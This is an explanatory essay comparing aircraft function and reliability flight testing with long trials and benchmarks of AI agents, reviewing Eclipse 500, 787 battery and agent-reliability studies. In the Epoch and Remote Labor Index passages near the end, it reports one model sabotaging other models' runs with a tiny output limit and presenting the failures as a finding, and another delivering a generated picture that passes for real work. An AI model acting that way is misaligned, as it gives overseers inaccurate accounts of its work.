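# Function and reliability flight testing as a model for realistic trials of AI agents

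## Function and reliability testing, AI agents and benchmarks

Function and reliability testing is extended flying that imitates normal service. United States rules require at least 150 hours of it before the regulator approves most new aircraft designs, or 300 hours if the turbine engines are of a new type. The testing exists because a design that meets each written requirement separately can still have problems when crews operate it day after day.

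Developers of AI agents face what looks like a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and software that let it carry out tasks over many steps with little human help. Developers commonly measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and the agent usually starts each task afresh. They then release the agents to do work that goes on for months. The aviation rules do not concern AI, so the comparison may not be close enough to be useful, and this has to be checked.

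### The type certificate and the compliance test

A type certificate is the regulator's approval of an aircraft design, given before aircraft of that design enter service. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it under part 21 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, published online in the eCFR as *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*. Under these rules, the certificate includes the drawings, specifications, materials and manufacturing processes that define the design, along with its operating limitations, a data sheet and any special conditions. Each aircraft built to the design also needs its own airworthiness certificate. A manufacturer who later changes the design so much that the FAA would have to investigate nearly everything again must apply for a new type certificate. The FAA says certifying a new type takes between five and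 nine years.

To get the certificate, the manufacturer must show that the design meets every applicable requirement, and the FAA must agree. Where the design falls short of a requirement, something else about it must provide an equivalent level of safety. The FAA must also find that no feature or characteristic makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. The FAA cannot make that finding from a list of separate requirements, because it is a judgement about the whole aircraft.

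A compliance test checks an aircraft against one stated airworthiness requirement. For example, eCFR's *Climb* rule for large aircraft with one engine out sets a minimum climb gradient for an airliner that has just taken off and retracted its landing gear. If the airliner has two engines, the test assumes that the one whose loss affects it most has failed and the other is at take-off power. At a defined speed and weight, it must still be able to climb at a steady gradient of at least 2.4 per cent, or 24 metres up for every 1,000 metres forward. The minimum is 2.7 per cent with three engines and 3.0 per cent with four.

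Such a test is deliberately narrow. The rule fixes the aircraft's configuration, power, speed and weight, and the test team measures one quantity, which either meets the requirement or doesn't. Another team could repeat the test and should get the same answer. The test gives the team good evidence about the aircraft's climb but none about whether a door seal will leak after forty flights. FAA's *Type Certification*, the order that sets the agency's own procedures, also allows compliance to be shown through engineering analysis, physical inspection and similarity to earlier designs.

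### What 14 CFR 21.35 requires

Under the rule on flight tests, 14 CFR 21.35(b), the manufacturer must make all the flight tests that the FAA finds necessary. Subparagraph (b)(1) covers compliance tests, and (b)(2) covers function and reliability testing, which must determine whether there is "reasonable assurance" that the aircraft, including its components and equipment, is "reliable" and will "function properly".

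FAA's *AC 25-7D* (2018), an advisory circular that guides the flight testing of large aircraft, gives working definitions of two of those phrases. Equipment "functions properly" if it does its intended job without introducing a safety hazard, and it is "reliable" if it will go on doing so in service. A single good demonstration can establish proper function, but reliability is a claim about the future, so some amount of repeated use has to support it.

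Paragraph (f) sets the amount:

- at least 300 hours of operation for an aircraft with turbine engines of a type not previously used in a type-certificated aircraft, flown with a full complement of engines that conform to a type certificate;
- at least 150 hours for all other aircraft.

The requirement does not apply to gliders or to small, slow aeroplanes in the two lowest certification levels. A few other routes to a certificate, such as the one for surplus military aircraft, also do not include it. The *Flight Tests* rule of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) sets the same two minimums, with a somewhat different list of exceptions.

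The required hours are a minimum, and they must be flown on particular hardware. In the 300-hour case, according to the FAA's circular, the manufacturer must keep the same set of engines on the aircraft for at least 300 hours. Ten aircraft flying thirty hours each would reach the same total but would not serve the purpose, because no engine would have run for more than thirty hours.

The regulation sets no failure rate or level of statistical confidence for "reasonable assurance". According to a training sheet from ARSA (2025), the trade association of aircraft repair stations, the rule does not demand "technical certainty" that the aircraft functions properly. In practice, the FAA judges whether the standard is met after watching the aircraft work for a while.

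Simple arithmetic shows why it could hardly be more than that. Another section of part 21 covers twin-engine aircraft approved to fly far from any diversion airport. For approvals of up to 180 minutes, the eCFR text limits in-flight engine shutdowns across the world fleet to 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, or one per 50,000 engine-hours. A twin that flies for 300 hours accumulates 600 engine-hours. If its engines fail at the maximum permitted rate, the expected number of shutdowns in the programme is 0.012, and roughly 99 such programmes in 100 will finish without one. If the engines failed ten times as often, almost nine programmes in ten would still finish without a shutdown.

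So a test programme without failures is strong evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. Its strength depends on exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have appeared. A fault that strikes at random about once in every 50 flying hours has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 150. FAA's *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for Turbine-Powered Airplanes* (2011), a rule that extended the requirement to more small aircraft, describes the flying as a way to uncover flaws that would otherwise show up very early in an aircraft's life.

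### Late in the programme, and before the certificate

An aircraft flies its 150 or 300 hours of simulated airline service before approval, although some accounts describe them as a kind of probation afterward. These hours are not a separate block that starts only once the aircraft has passed its compliance tests.

FAA's *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for Turbine-Powered Airplanes* (2010), the proposal that led to the 2011 rule, describes function and reliability testing as simulated in-service operation of a new design before it receives its type certificate, the final design approval. The testing comes late in the process. Under section 21.35, the manufacturer must first have met the structural requirements, finished the necessary ground inspections and tests, shown that the aircraft conforms to the type design, and given the FAA a report of its own flight tests. By then, according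 to the proposal, the configuration has met much and perhaps most of what the certificate requires. The crew is therefore flying something close to the aircraft the manufacturer will build and sell.

But the applicant must also meet those same four conditions before the official compliance flights. The regulation does not require one kind of flying to finish before the other starts, and in practice they run together. In its circular, the FAA describes "considerable overlap" between the two programmes and says that nobody can identify a definite point where one gives way to the other.

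The FAA confirmed in 2011 that some flying done for compliance can count towards the function and reliability hours, as long as the aircraft had already met the four conditions when it flew. For a new engine type, the circular describes it as desirable to dedicate at least 150 of the 300 hours to function and reliability testing on an aircraft in production configuration, and the British CAA's *Flying Time for Function and Reliability Testing* recommends the same split. This matters when borrowing the figure for another field, because a "300-hour" programme may include only about 150 hours flown solely for function and reliability testing.

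Before the FAA approves the design, the manufacturer has to deal with any unsafe feature the flights reveal and any failure to meet the functional or reliability standards. A design change during testing may require more flights. The FAA issues the certificate only after its certification board has gone through the outstanding items at a final meeting.

The 150 or 300 hours of function and reliability testing are part of approving an aircraft's design and are separate from the proving tests needed to approve an airline's operation. eCFR's *Aircraft proving tests* rule requires at least 100 hours of proving tests, on top of the certification tests, before an airline may use a type of aircraft in a kind of operation for which that type has not yet been proven.

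### What an AI agent consists of

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer wraps it in software that can act on its output. Suppose a company wants an agent to process invoices from its suppliers. The software gives the model its instructions and the day's first invoice. The model outputs a request to use a tool, such as one that looks up the matching purchase order. The software carries out the look-up and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces its next request, which might be to enter the amount in the ledger or write to the supplier about a discrepancy. The loop continues until the model signals that the job is done or the software reaches a limit on time, steps or money.

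A tester has to examine the agent's tools, surrounding software and permissions as well as the model. The tools determine what the agent can do at all. The surrounding software controls what information the model receives, what it carries over from one day to the next, and what happens when a tool returns an error. The permissions determine which accounts the agent can open, whether it can send a payment or only prepare one, and which actions need a person's approval. The same misread invoice takes a clerk a minute to correct if the agent can only draft payments, but costs money if the agent can send them.

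In agent testing, then, the counterpart of an aircraft design is the whole assembly, with its version and permissions stated. Results for the model alone, or for the model with different tools, come from a different system and may not hold for this one, much as flight data from an early prototype may not hold for the aircraft delivered to customers.

### How a benchmark scores one

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In one possible task for the invoice agent, the tester sets up an isolated computer with a small ledger, a list of purchase orders and a mailbox containing twelve invoices, one of which repeats an earlier invoice under a new number. The agent is told to enter all valid invoices and hold back any that the company should not pay. When it stops, a scoring program compares the ledger with the correct one. The agent passes if it has entered the eleven valid invoices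 and put the duplicate on hold, and fails if anything differs. The tester then wipes the computer, and the next task starts from its own clean copy.

The score is usually the share of tasks passed, so an agent that passes 410 tasks out of 500 scores 82 per cent. If the tasks were a random sample of a larger body of similar work, the standard error would be the square root of 0.82 × 0.18 / 500, or about 1.7 percentage points, and a second sample of the same size would probably give a score within a few points of the first. A benchmark can reach this precision in an afternoon of computing largely because each task starts fresh. Every agent meets the same conditions, one task cannot affect the next, and a tester can run hundreds of tasks side by side.

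A benchmark task resembles a compliance test in that both fix the conditions and require one result that others can reproduce. But the law sets the pass mark for a compliance test, and passing one requirement does not make up for failing another. An airliner that met 82 per cent of its airworthiness requirements would not get a certificate. A benchmark score is an average, and a score of 82 per cent does not by itself show whether the agent is good enough to work on a real ledger, or whether its 90 failures were harmless omissions or payments to the wrong people.

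The company also will not wipe the computer every evening, so the real agent starts on Tuesday with Monday's ledger, including any mistakes it made.

### The case for a longer trial

An agent's version of the 150 hours could be an extended trial in which it does routine work under realistic conditions while somebody records its failures. The idea is appealing, but two questions need answers before anyone builds a testing programme on it.

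One question is whether a long trial of routine use gives evidence that short benchmarks cannot. The trial would have to find faults that the same effort spent on more and better benchmark tasks would have missed, since almost any further testing of a complicated system will find some faults. Such faults are plausible in aircraft because parts heat up, shake, get wet and wear. A model's parameters do not wear out, so if an agent goes wrong in its third week in a way that it never did on its first day, the cause must lie in the records and half-finished work that have built up around it, the odd requests that real users make, or changes to the systems it depends on.

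People also have to supply the work for a trial, watch the agent and clear up after it, and some of its mistakes will do real harm before anyone notices. The length of the trial matters too. An aircraft design that takes five to nine years to certify can fit in a few hundred hours of extra flying without much difficulty. But a developer may replace the model inside an agent within months, and if the trial outlasts the version it tested, its results describe a product that nobody uses any more.

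## What function and reliability testing has caught and missed

The requirement for function and reliability testing dates from 1947, when the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then set American airworthiness rules, began to require a "service test" of new aircraft. According to the FAA's 2010 proposal, a study of accidents and maintenance problems in recent models had shown that operators could have extensive difficulties when a new type first entered service. In 1950 the board exempted aeroplanes weighing 6,000 pounds (about 2,700 kg) or less. It expected people to use them mainly as personal aircraft, and experience seemed to show that the burden on manufacturers was out of proportion to the safety gained.

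That exemption lasted about sixty years, until a small jet gave the FAA reason to reconsider it.

### The Eclipse 500 and its voluntary programme

The Eclipse 500 was a twin-engine jet with up to six seats, and one pilot could fly it. Its maker, Eclipse Aviation, had never built an aircraft before. The design relied heavily on an integrated computer system, which ran the cockpit displays and controlled the landing gear, cabin pressure and trim. The jet had no separate back-up instruments. It was far more complicated than the personal aircraft of 1950, but it was exempt from function and reliability testing because it weighed less than 6,000 pounds.

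Eclipse volunteered for 200 hours of function and reliability testing, 100 before the type certificate and 100 after. According to FAA's *Special Certification Review* (2008), the company finished the first 100 hours on 29 September 2006 and the FAA issued the certificate the next day. The FAA's certification team did not see the programme as a requirement, and nobody had defined what would count as passing. Eclipse still used some of the results as evidence that it complied with the general rules on equipment.

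The flying found faults. Eclipse flew all 100 hours in the two weeks before the certificate, according to *FAA's Certification of the Eclipse EA-500 Very Light Jet* (Scovel, 2008), testimony to Congress by the Transportation Department's Inspector General. In that time the pilots encountered at least 4 false stall warnings, 10 cockpit screens that froze or went blank, and 18 flap failures or flap failure messages, which is about one event every three hours. Scovel's table of problems before the certificate also includes 20 failures of the computers that calculate airspeed and altitude, and 7 autopilot failures.

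Eclipse dealt with the faults by adding procedures to the flight manual and correcting the software later. For example, a coding error could interrupt communication between two computers and make a pilot's display reset for about 15 seconds, sometimes several times in a row. The manual included a procedure for this, and Eclipse issued the corrected software in January 2007, almost four months after receiving the certificate.

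Scovel and the FAA disagreed about what this meant. Scovel argued that users went on to report the same problems and that the FAA should have been more diligent. The FAA's review team, whose members had not worked on the original certification, concluded that the jet met the requirements for displays, stall speeds, trim and flaps, the four areas they examined. They also found that some of the later events had different causes. For instance, two stall warnings in service came from a loose connector and faulty probes and were unrelated to the earlier ones. By then operators had reported only one "flap fail" message in service, so the software correction seems to have worked.

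Even by the FAA's account, though, the 100 hours of testing revealed frequent faults, and the FAA issued the certificate without waiting for them to be fixed. No pass mark had been agreed beforehand, so the results gave no clear reason to delay.

Many of the false stall warnings occurred because the approach speeds in the flight manual were too low. Eclipse had documented 120 stalls to show compliance, and the stall warning system met its requirements. But when a separate group of FAA pilots, whose job was to judge whether the jet was ready for users, flew approaches at the published speeds, they came too close to a stall and set off the warning. An FAA test pilot identified the problem in November 2006. Eclipse changed the manual and the warnings essentially stopped, before any aircraft had left the company's control. The compliance tests had covered the aircraft, but it took pilots following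 the manual's instructions to expose this fault.

### Problems after delivery

Commercial operators in the United States must file a service difficulty report when they find certain failures or defects. The review team examined 85 such reports on the Eclipse 500, filed between 29 July 2007 and 13 May 2008 and covering 28 aircraft. Thirteen were about cockpit messages that the airspeed readings disagreed, 11 about trim, 8 about brakes and 6 about tyres that failed on landing. The team concluded that most of the reports came from reliability problems separate from compliance with the FAA's minimum standards. Function and reliability testing is supposed to catch such problems. The FAA also issued six airworthiness directives for the Eclipse 500, which are mandatory orders to correct an unsafe condition, in the year from November 2007.

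The 85 reports do not give a failure rate. Eclipse had delivered about 235 jets by the time of the review, but one company, DayJet, operated 27 of the 28 aircraft in the reports. DayJet's aircraft had flown much more than the others, and private owners did not have to file reports. Even commercial operators did not report everything. The FAA office that oversaw them knew of many failed autopilot servos and leaking fire-extinguisher bottles that never reached the reporting system.

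### The FAA's judgement, fault by fault

In its 2010 proposal to end the exemption for turbine aircraft, the FAA reviewed seven of the jet's problems and asked whether a full, mandatory programme of 150 or 300 hours, flown in various environments and locations, might have revealed them. It thought the programme might have revealed five and was less likely to have revealed the other two.

| Problem | What brought it out | Would a full programme have found it? |
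|---|---|---|
| Pitch and rudder trim | Unreliable actuators, root cause not established | Possibly |
| Water in the airspeed system | Flight in humid air, with no drain in the probe | Possibly |
| Engine surges | Hard carbon building up on fixed vanes in the engine | Possibly |
| Brakes | Poor removal of air from the brake lines in maintenance | Possibly |
| Tyres | Fast touchdowns and hard braking, with no anti-skid system | Possibly |
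| Autopilot disengaging | Turbulence | Less likely |
| Flawed engine-control software | A throttle failure | Less likely |

The FAA said only that it had considered the chances of duplicating the conditions that caused each problem, along with other risk factors. The details of two of the problems make the distinction clearer.

The airspeed fault began with the pitot probe, a tube on the nose that measures the pressure of the oncoming air. Regulations required the system to drain moisture, but the Eclipse probe had no drain. Eclipse argued that a heater would dry out any water. FAA engineers in Fort Worth were not comfortable with this and declined to approve the design, but another FAA office accepted it. The test flights were mostly in New Mexico's dry, clear weather and showed almost no sign of trouble. When the jets went to humid places such as Florida, water collected in the probe and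 froze, and the airspeed readings began to disagree.

This could happen without any other part failing, on any jet with that probe. The FAA estimated a 70 to 75% chance that a mandatory programme would have caught it, but gave no estimate for the other six problems. The chance of catching it depends on where the aircraft flies, and another 100 hours over New Mexico would probably have added very little. Users told Scovel's investigators that the tyre failures had a similar origin. Eclipse had given the jet soft tyres for landing on grass and dirt strips, but the users landed almost entirely on paved runways.

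The engine-control fault emerged through a chain of events on 5 June 2008, when the throttle of an Eclipse 500 failed on approach to Chicago Midway airport and its engines went to maximum power. The pilots consulted the emergency procedures and shut one engine down. The other then dropped to idle and stopped responding to the throttle. They landed safely with two passengers aboard. FAA engineers later re-examined the software and found flaws in its logic. A test programme could have revealed the fault only if a throttle had failed in a similar way during the programme.

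The throttle assembly in that jet had run for only 238 hours. The Eclipse had a newly developed engine, so a mandatory programme would probably have lasted 300 hours and run the test aircraft's throttles for longer than the ones that failed. But one early failure among more than 200 jets does not make it likely that a test aircraft would have had one. An engineer who listed the ways a throttle signal could go wrong and simulated each of them would have been much more likely to find the flaw.

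The FAA's verdict on the autopilot is less convincing. People who contacted its safety hotline said that the autopilot often disengaged even in light turbulence and was hard to re-engage. If so, 150 hours of flying in varied weather should have revealed the problem, and the autopilot had already failed seven times before the FAA issued the certificate. The FAA's review team received the hotline information late and said it needed more study, so it is unclear how often the autopilot disengaged.

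Function and reliability testing might not have caught the trim problems. The FAA's list covers only pitch and rudder trim, and Eclipse had not established a root cause for those problems, so it is hard to know what would have reproduced them. The list leaves out roll trim, although operators reported many problems with it. The review team attributed these to small variations in how Eclipse built the wings and ailerons, which could add up in one jet but not in another. A test programme that used one or two well-built aircraft could easily miss the roll-trim problems.

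Five out of seven is therefore not a detection rate. The FAA made the judgement in hindsight, in a document where it argued for more testing, and nobody flew the longer programme to check. All seven problems had survived into service, so the count excludes faults that earlier testing had removed. It also depends on someone acting on what the flying revealed, and the jet's first 100 hours give some reason to doubt that anyone would have.

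### Objections to extending the rule

Five commenters responded to the proposal, and the FAA answered them in its 2011 final rule. One, Aero-Cert, objected to using Eclipse as evidence. An individual commenter added that an experienced design organisation would not have had the problems of an inexperienced one. The FAA replied that the applicant's expertise is not a factor in the requirement, and that Eclipse had shown that a manufacturer could get approval for a very light jet that weighed less than the limit. This is a good reason to end an exemption based on weight, but it does not show that an experienced manufacturer would learn as much from the flight testing as Eclipse might have.

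The individual commenter also thought that proper oversight during design approval was the better remedy. The FAA agreed that oversight is a primary objective but said that it was changing only which aircraft the requirement covers. The Eclipse record supports this objection more than the FAA's short answer suggests. The FAA had set itself a target of certifying the jet by September 2006. When it met the target, Eclipse's software supplier had completed only 23 of the 65 tests needed to meet the industry standard, according to Scovel. The FAA office responsible had started the flight-test work with one pilot and no flight-test engineer. More hours of flying would not have fixed any of these problems. Even with the pitot probe, the FAA's best example, its own engineers had doubted the design on paper. Realistic flying could have provided evidence to settle the argument, since a few weeks in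 Florida would probably have shown whether the heater was enough.

Cessna, a long-established maker of light aircraft, argued that if a manufacturer put a proven turbine engine in a simple, well-developed aeroplane, 150 hours of function and reliability testing would probably not reveal anything that proper certification testing had missed. The FAA replied that the commenters had supplied no data and that it expected benefits of at least three to six times the cost. But it had calculated those benefits from the Eclipse pitot problem alone, so the figure is weak evidence of the benefits for simple aircraft.

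Cessna suggested deciding case by case whether to require function and reliability testing, based on features such as the number of complex integrated systems. The FAA accepted that complexity might be an appropriate criterion but thought it would be difficult and slow to agree on a definition, so it extended the requirement to all turbine-powered aeroplanes. Cessna was probably right that the value of this flying depends on how much of the design is new, but the rulemaking contains no count of faults found in past programmes to test the idea. The closest evidence is the FAA's estimate that failures during the flying extend a programme by an average of 10 per cent, which suggests that test crews do find some faults that need more flying.

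### The Boeing 787 battery failures

Boeing had far more experience than Eclipse, and its 787 went through the full process. Boeing (2011) announced the end of certification flying in August 2011, after a month that included function and reliability testing. Aviation Week's *Dreamliner enters final phase of testing* described that testing as normal and non-normal operations in a realistic, airline-like setting. The whole flight-test programme included more than 1,700 flights and almost 5,000 hours, according to New Atlas.

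On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at a gate in Boston after its passengers had left. A mechanic found flames at one of the aircraft's two large lithium-ion batteries. The airline had received the aircraft less than three weeks earlier, and it had flown 169 hours. Nine days later, the battery in the other position, which was the same model, failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 flying over Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. The FAA then grounded US 787s.

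The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) compares these events with Boeing's estimate that a battery cell would vent, or release its contents under pressure, about once in 10 million flight hours. Both failures involved venting, and the 787s in service had flown less than 52,000 hours in total by then. At the predicted rate, about 0.005 events would be expected in that time. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three cell-heating events in under 250,000 hours and judged that the method behind the prediction was probably inappropriate.

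No realistic amount of simulated airline service was likely to catch this. Two events in 52,000 hours is one per 26,000 hours. At that rate, a 300-hour programme has about a 1 per cent chance of including an event, and all 5,000 hours of the 787's test flying had less than a one in five chance. The true rate is uncertain with so few events, but using the Japanese count would make both chances smaller. The Boston aircraft was almost new when the fault appeared, but it occurred in only a few aircraft in the fleet.

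The better opportunities to find the fault were on the ground. Boeing's estimate of the battery's failure rate came from the manufacturer, GS Yuasa, which had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use and had seen none fail. The NTSB found no documented analysis of whether those cells were under the same stresses as cells in an aircraft. Boeing also assumed that if one cell short-circuited and overheated, the cells beside it would not do the same. Much of the support for this assumption came from a single test in 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a development battery. That cell released smoke, and the cells beside it grew warmer but did not vent.

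GS Yuasa had obtained that reassuring test result at a temperature typical of the battery's compartment in flight. After the Boston fire, investigators repeated the test at the battery's maximum operating temperature of 70°C, and the overheating spread to every cell. Japanese investigators ran three more nail tests, and the overheating spread in the two where they had grounded the battery case, as it is on the aircraft. For a failure this rare and serious, testers have to cause the first fault deliberately and then make the conditions as bad as the design allows.

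### The C919's 100 hours with an airline

China's C919 airliner is a more recent example, but its 100 hours came after approval. It received its type certificate in September 2022 and entered airline service in May 2023 (Fortune, 2024). Between those dates, China Eastern Airlines began a 100-hour programme of flights without passengers. The programme was meant to confirm operational safety, the reliability of maintenance and the airline's ability to support the aircraft, according to *China's first C919 on 100-hour verification flight to ensure safety* (Chen, Liu and Gong, 2022). Airways reported that each flight imitated the whole operation, including servicing, loading, dispatch and boarding. The programme was therefore closer to the proving tests that American airlines carry out than to a manufacturer's function and reliability testing.

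One of the thrust reversers on a C919, which redirect engine thrust to slow the aircraft, reportedly failed to open when the plane landed in Beijing on 1 February 2023. The airline cancelled the next leg to Hefei and flew the aircraft back to Shanghai. Asia Times took this account from Chinese media, while Pandaily's *China's C919 Passenger Jet Rumored to Experience Failure During Verification Flight* traced it to social media posts, so it is plausible but not firmly established.

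The programme then fell behind. China Eastern had planned to finish it in February, but Air Data News found from flight-tracking records that the aircraft made only three flights after that month and none between 23 March and 17 May. The Air Current reported speculation that the proving flights had revealed faults, but neither outlet established why the aircraft stopped flying. If the thrust reverser report is right, the proving flights exposed a fault before the aircraft carried paying passengers and showed the airline how such a fault affects the rest of the day's schedule.

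### Which faults this testing suits

The method works best on faults that most copies of a design share and that ordinary use reveals within a few hundred hours. Examples include a missing drain, carbon deposits, tyres that do not suit the runways and wrong speeds in a manual. Some of these take time to develop, so a short test would miss them. Others need only the right conditions, such as humid air, paved runways or pilots who rely on the published instructions, so for these the variety of the flying matters more than its length.

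Function and reliability testing is a poor way to find rare failures, however serious, or faults that stay hidden until something else breaks. Engineers can look for both by analysing how parts might fail and then causing those failures on purpose, as investigators eventually did with the 787 battery. Faults that vary from one aircraft to the next require a check of each aircraft, because a good one won't show them however long it flies. The Eclipse review team expected the roll-trim problem to show up when Eclipse test-flew each new jet before delivery.

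## What short benchmarks of AI agents leave unmeasured

Researchers have measured several ways in which agents fall short of their benchmark scores, and better short tests could cover most of them. If a tester can name the missing condition and set it up on a clean copy of the workspace, a better benchmark will measure its effect sooner and more cheaply than a long trial. A long trial is worthwhile for failures that take weeks of work to build up, that depend on how real people behave, or that nobody thought to test for.

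### Success that does not repeat

If testers run each task only once, they cannot tell some very different agents apart. Suppose a fifth of a company's invoices are scans, and two agents each process 80 per cent of the invoices correctly. The first gets every typed invoice right and every scan wrong, while the second has an 80 per cent chance of success on any invoice. The company could use the first agent immediately by sending the scans to a clerk, but with the second, the clerk would have to check every invoice.

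Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, put a number on this difference, which they call outcome consistency. The tester runs each task several times and works out p, the share of runs that succeed. The task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score C is the mean over all T tasks:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task scores (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64, if an agent succeeds on 90 per cent of its attempts, and 0 if it succeeds on half of them. The agent that fails only on scans scores 1 overall, while the agent with an 80 per cent chance on everything scores 0.36. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

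Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26. They calculated twelve measures in four groups.

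| Property | What the measures cover | What the tester does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 measures) | Whether the outcome, the mix of actions, their order and the resources used repeat | Runs each task five times | Outcomes vary a lot for all models |
| Robustness (3) | How much success survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Injects faults with a probability of 0.2, alters formats, writes five paraphrases | Most models cope with faults and formats, but many are sensitive to wording |
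| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures | Asks for a confidence rating after each task | Stated confidence matches average success better than before, but on GAIA it separates successes from failures no better |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | Has an AI model judge the record of each run | Fewer breaches, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

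Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but the combined reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The combined score leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare but very harmful breach.

Part of this lag may come from the formula for consistency. When an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its accuracy on that task rises by 50 points and its consistency falls from 1 to 0. The team also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. But a small model would also score as consistent if it failed the same tasks every time.

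Five runs per task is also a small sample. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each of K independent runs, its expected score for a task is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. An agent that succeeds half the time averages 0.2 over five runs instead of 0, and one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time averages 0.71 instead of 0.64. A small test tends to make agents look more consistent than they are, so the low scores are hard to dismiss as a result of too few runs. More runs would give a better estimate.

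### Longer tasks

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. For *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need, from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours. They tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with two kinds of surrounding software and three attempts at each task, for a total of 23,392 runs. With the simpler software, the average success rate fell from 76.3 per cent on the shortest tasks to 52.1 per cent on the longest.

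Khanal and colleagues argue that reliability falls faster than task length grows. They start from a simple model in which each step fails independently with probability ε, so an agent gets through T steps with probability (1 − ε)^T. For a task four times as long, the expected success rate is the short task's rate raised to the fourth power. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8 per cent of the short tasks, so its expected rate on tasks that take a person between 30 minutes and 2 hours was about 33 per cent, but its actual rate was 22.2 per cent. Mistral Nemo also did worse than predicted on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, succeeding on 12.1 per cent rather than 28.6. They attribute these shortfalls to linked mistakes, because an agent that has formed a wrong idea tends to keep acting on it.

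That may well happen, but their full results are weaker evidence for it than those two examples. On tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, eight of the ten models did better than the fourth-power formula predicts. For DeepSeek V3, for example, the formula predicts a success rate of about 74 per cent, but the model reached 84.8. The longest tasks also seem to have been harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air failed to finish even the first part of the task in 1 per cent of its short runs and 25 per cent of its longest ones. So success does fall on longer tasks, but it is not clear that it falls faster than it would if errors were independent.

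The effect also depends heavily on the kind of work. When Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit, the average score for software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks take a person 45 to 60 minutes but need only four to eight tool calls. An agent that processes invoices might therefore handle long tasks much better than one that rewrites software.

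Each of these runs began in a fresh copy of the workspace, so the study covers long tasks but not long use of one workspace. An invoice agent that works for three months does thousands of short tasks in the same workspace, and a single two-hour task is a poor substitute for that. The test is at least cheap, since Khanal and colleagues estimate that all 23,392 runs cost between $80 and $120 in total.

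### Passing a test and doing acceptable work

A scoring program can pass work that a person would reject. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects, and an agent is counted as solving an issue if its code change passes automated tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes broke other code or did not fix the problem, and others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards.

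The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR also gave them 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they approved only 68 per cent of those. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34 per cent approval would score 50. After this correction, the models' approval rates were still on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Without it, the gap would have looked like 35 points. Anyone who plans to have people grade an agent's work should therefore include some human work for comparison.

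The newest model in that comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would. Some of the gap might disappear after one round of review. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that automated tests can also reject working solutions that differ from the developer's, because developers write the tests to check one particular change. METR checked for this and found it in only one of 27 issues.

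More recent models have done much better on such benchmarks, but people still reject a lot of their work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has graded models on tasks from its staff's work, using the standard it expects of employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that none of six models met that standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

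In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65 per cent of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra was testing other models and set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. A scoring program that checked only for a completed experiment and a written conclusion could easily have passed this work. The researchers had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one attempt and Epoch now partly automates that step.

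The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, together worth more than $140,000. They represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of about 25 hours each. Human judges compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index came out. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5.

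At that pace, a measured gap between benchmark scores and acceptable work can be out of date within months. The index's results are also a reason to doubt Khanal and colleagues' emphasis on length, since the models' success rates did not fall on projects that had taken a professional longer.

Human judges are slow, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI judge. The center tuned the judge until its results matched the human ones for older models, but it passed far too many of the newer models' projects. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 per cent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom. The picture should have been rendered from the project's 3D model, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge would have had to open the 3D file to notice. The AI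 judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer compare versions, but a company could not use it to decide whether the work was good enough.

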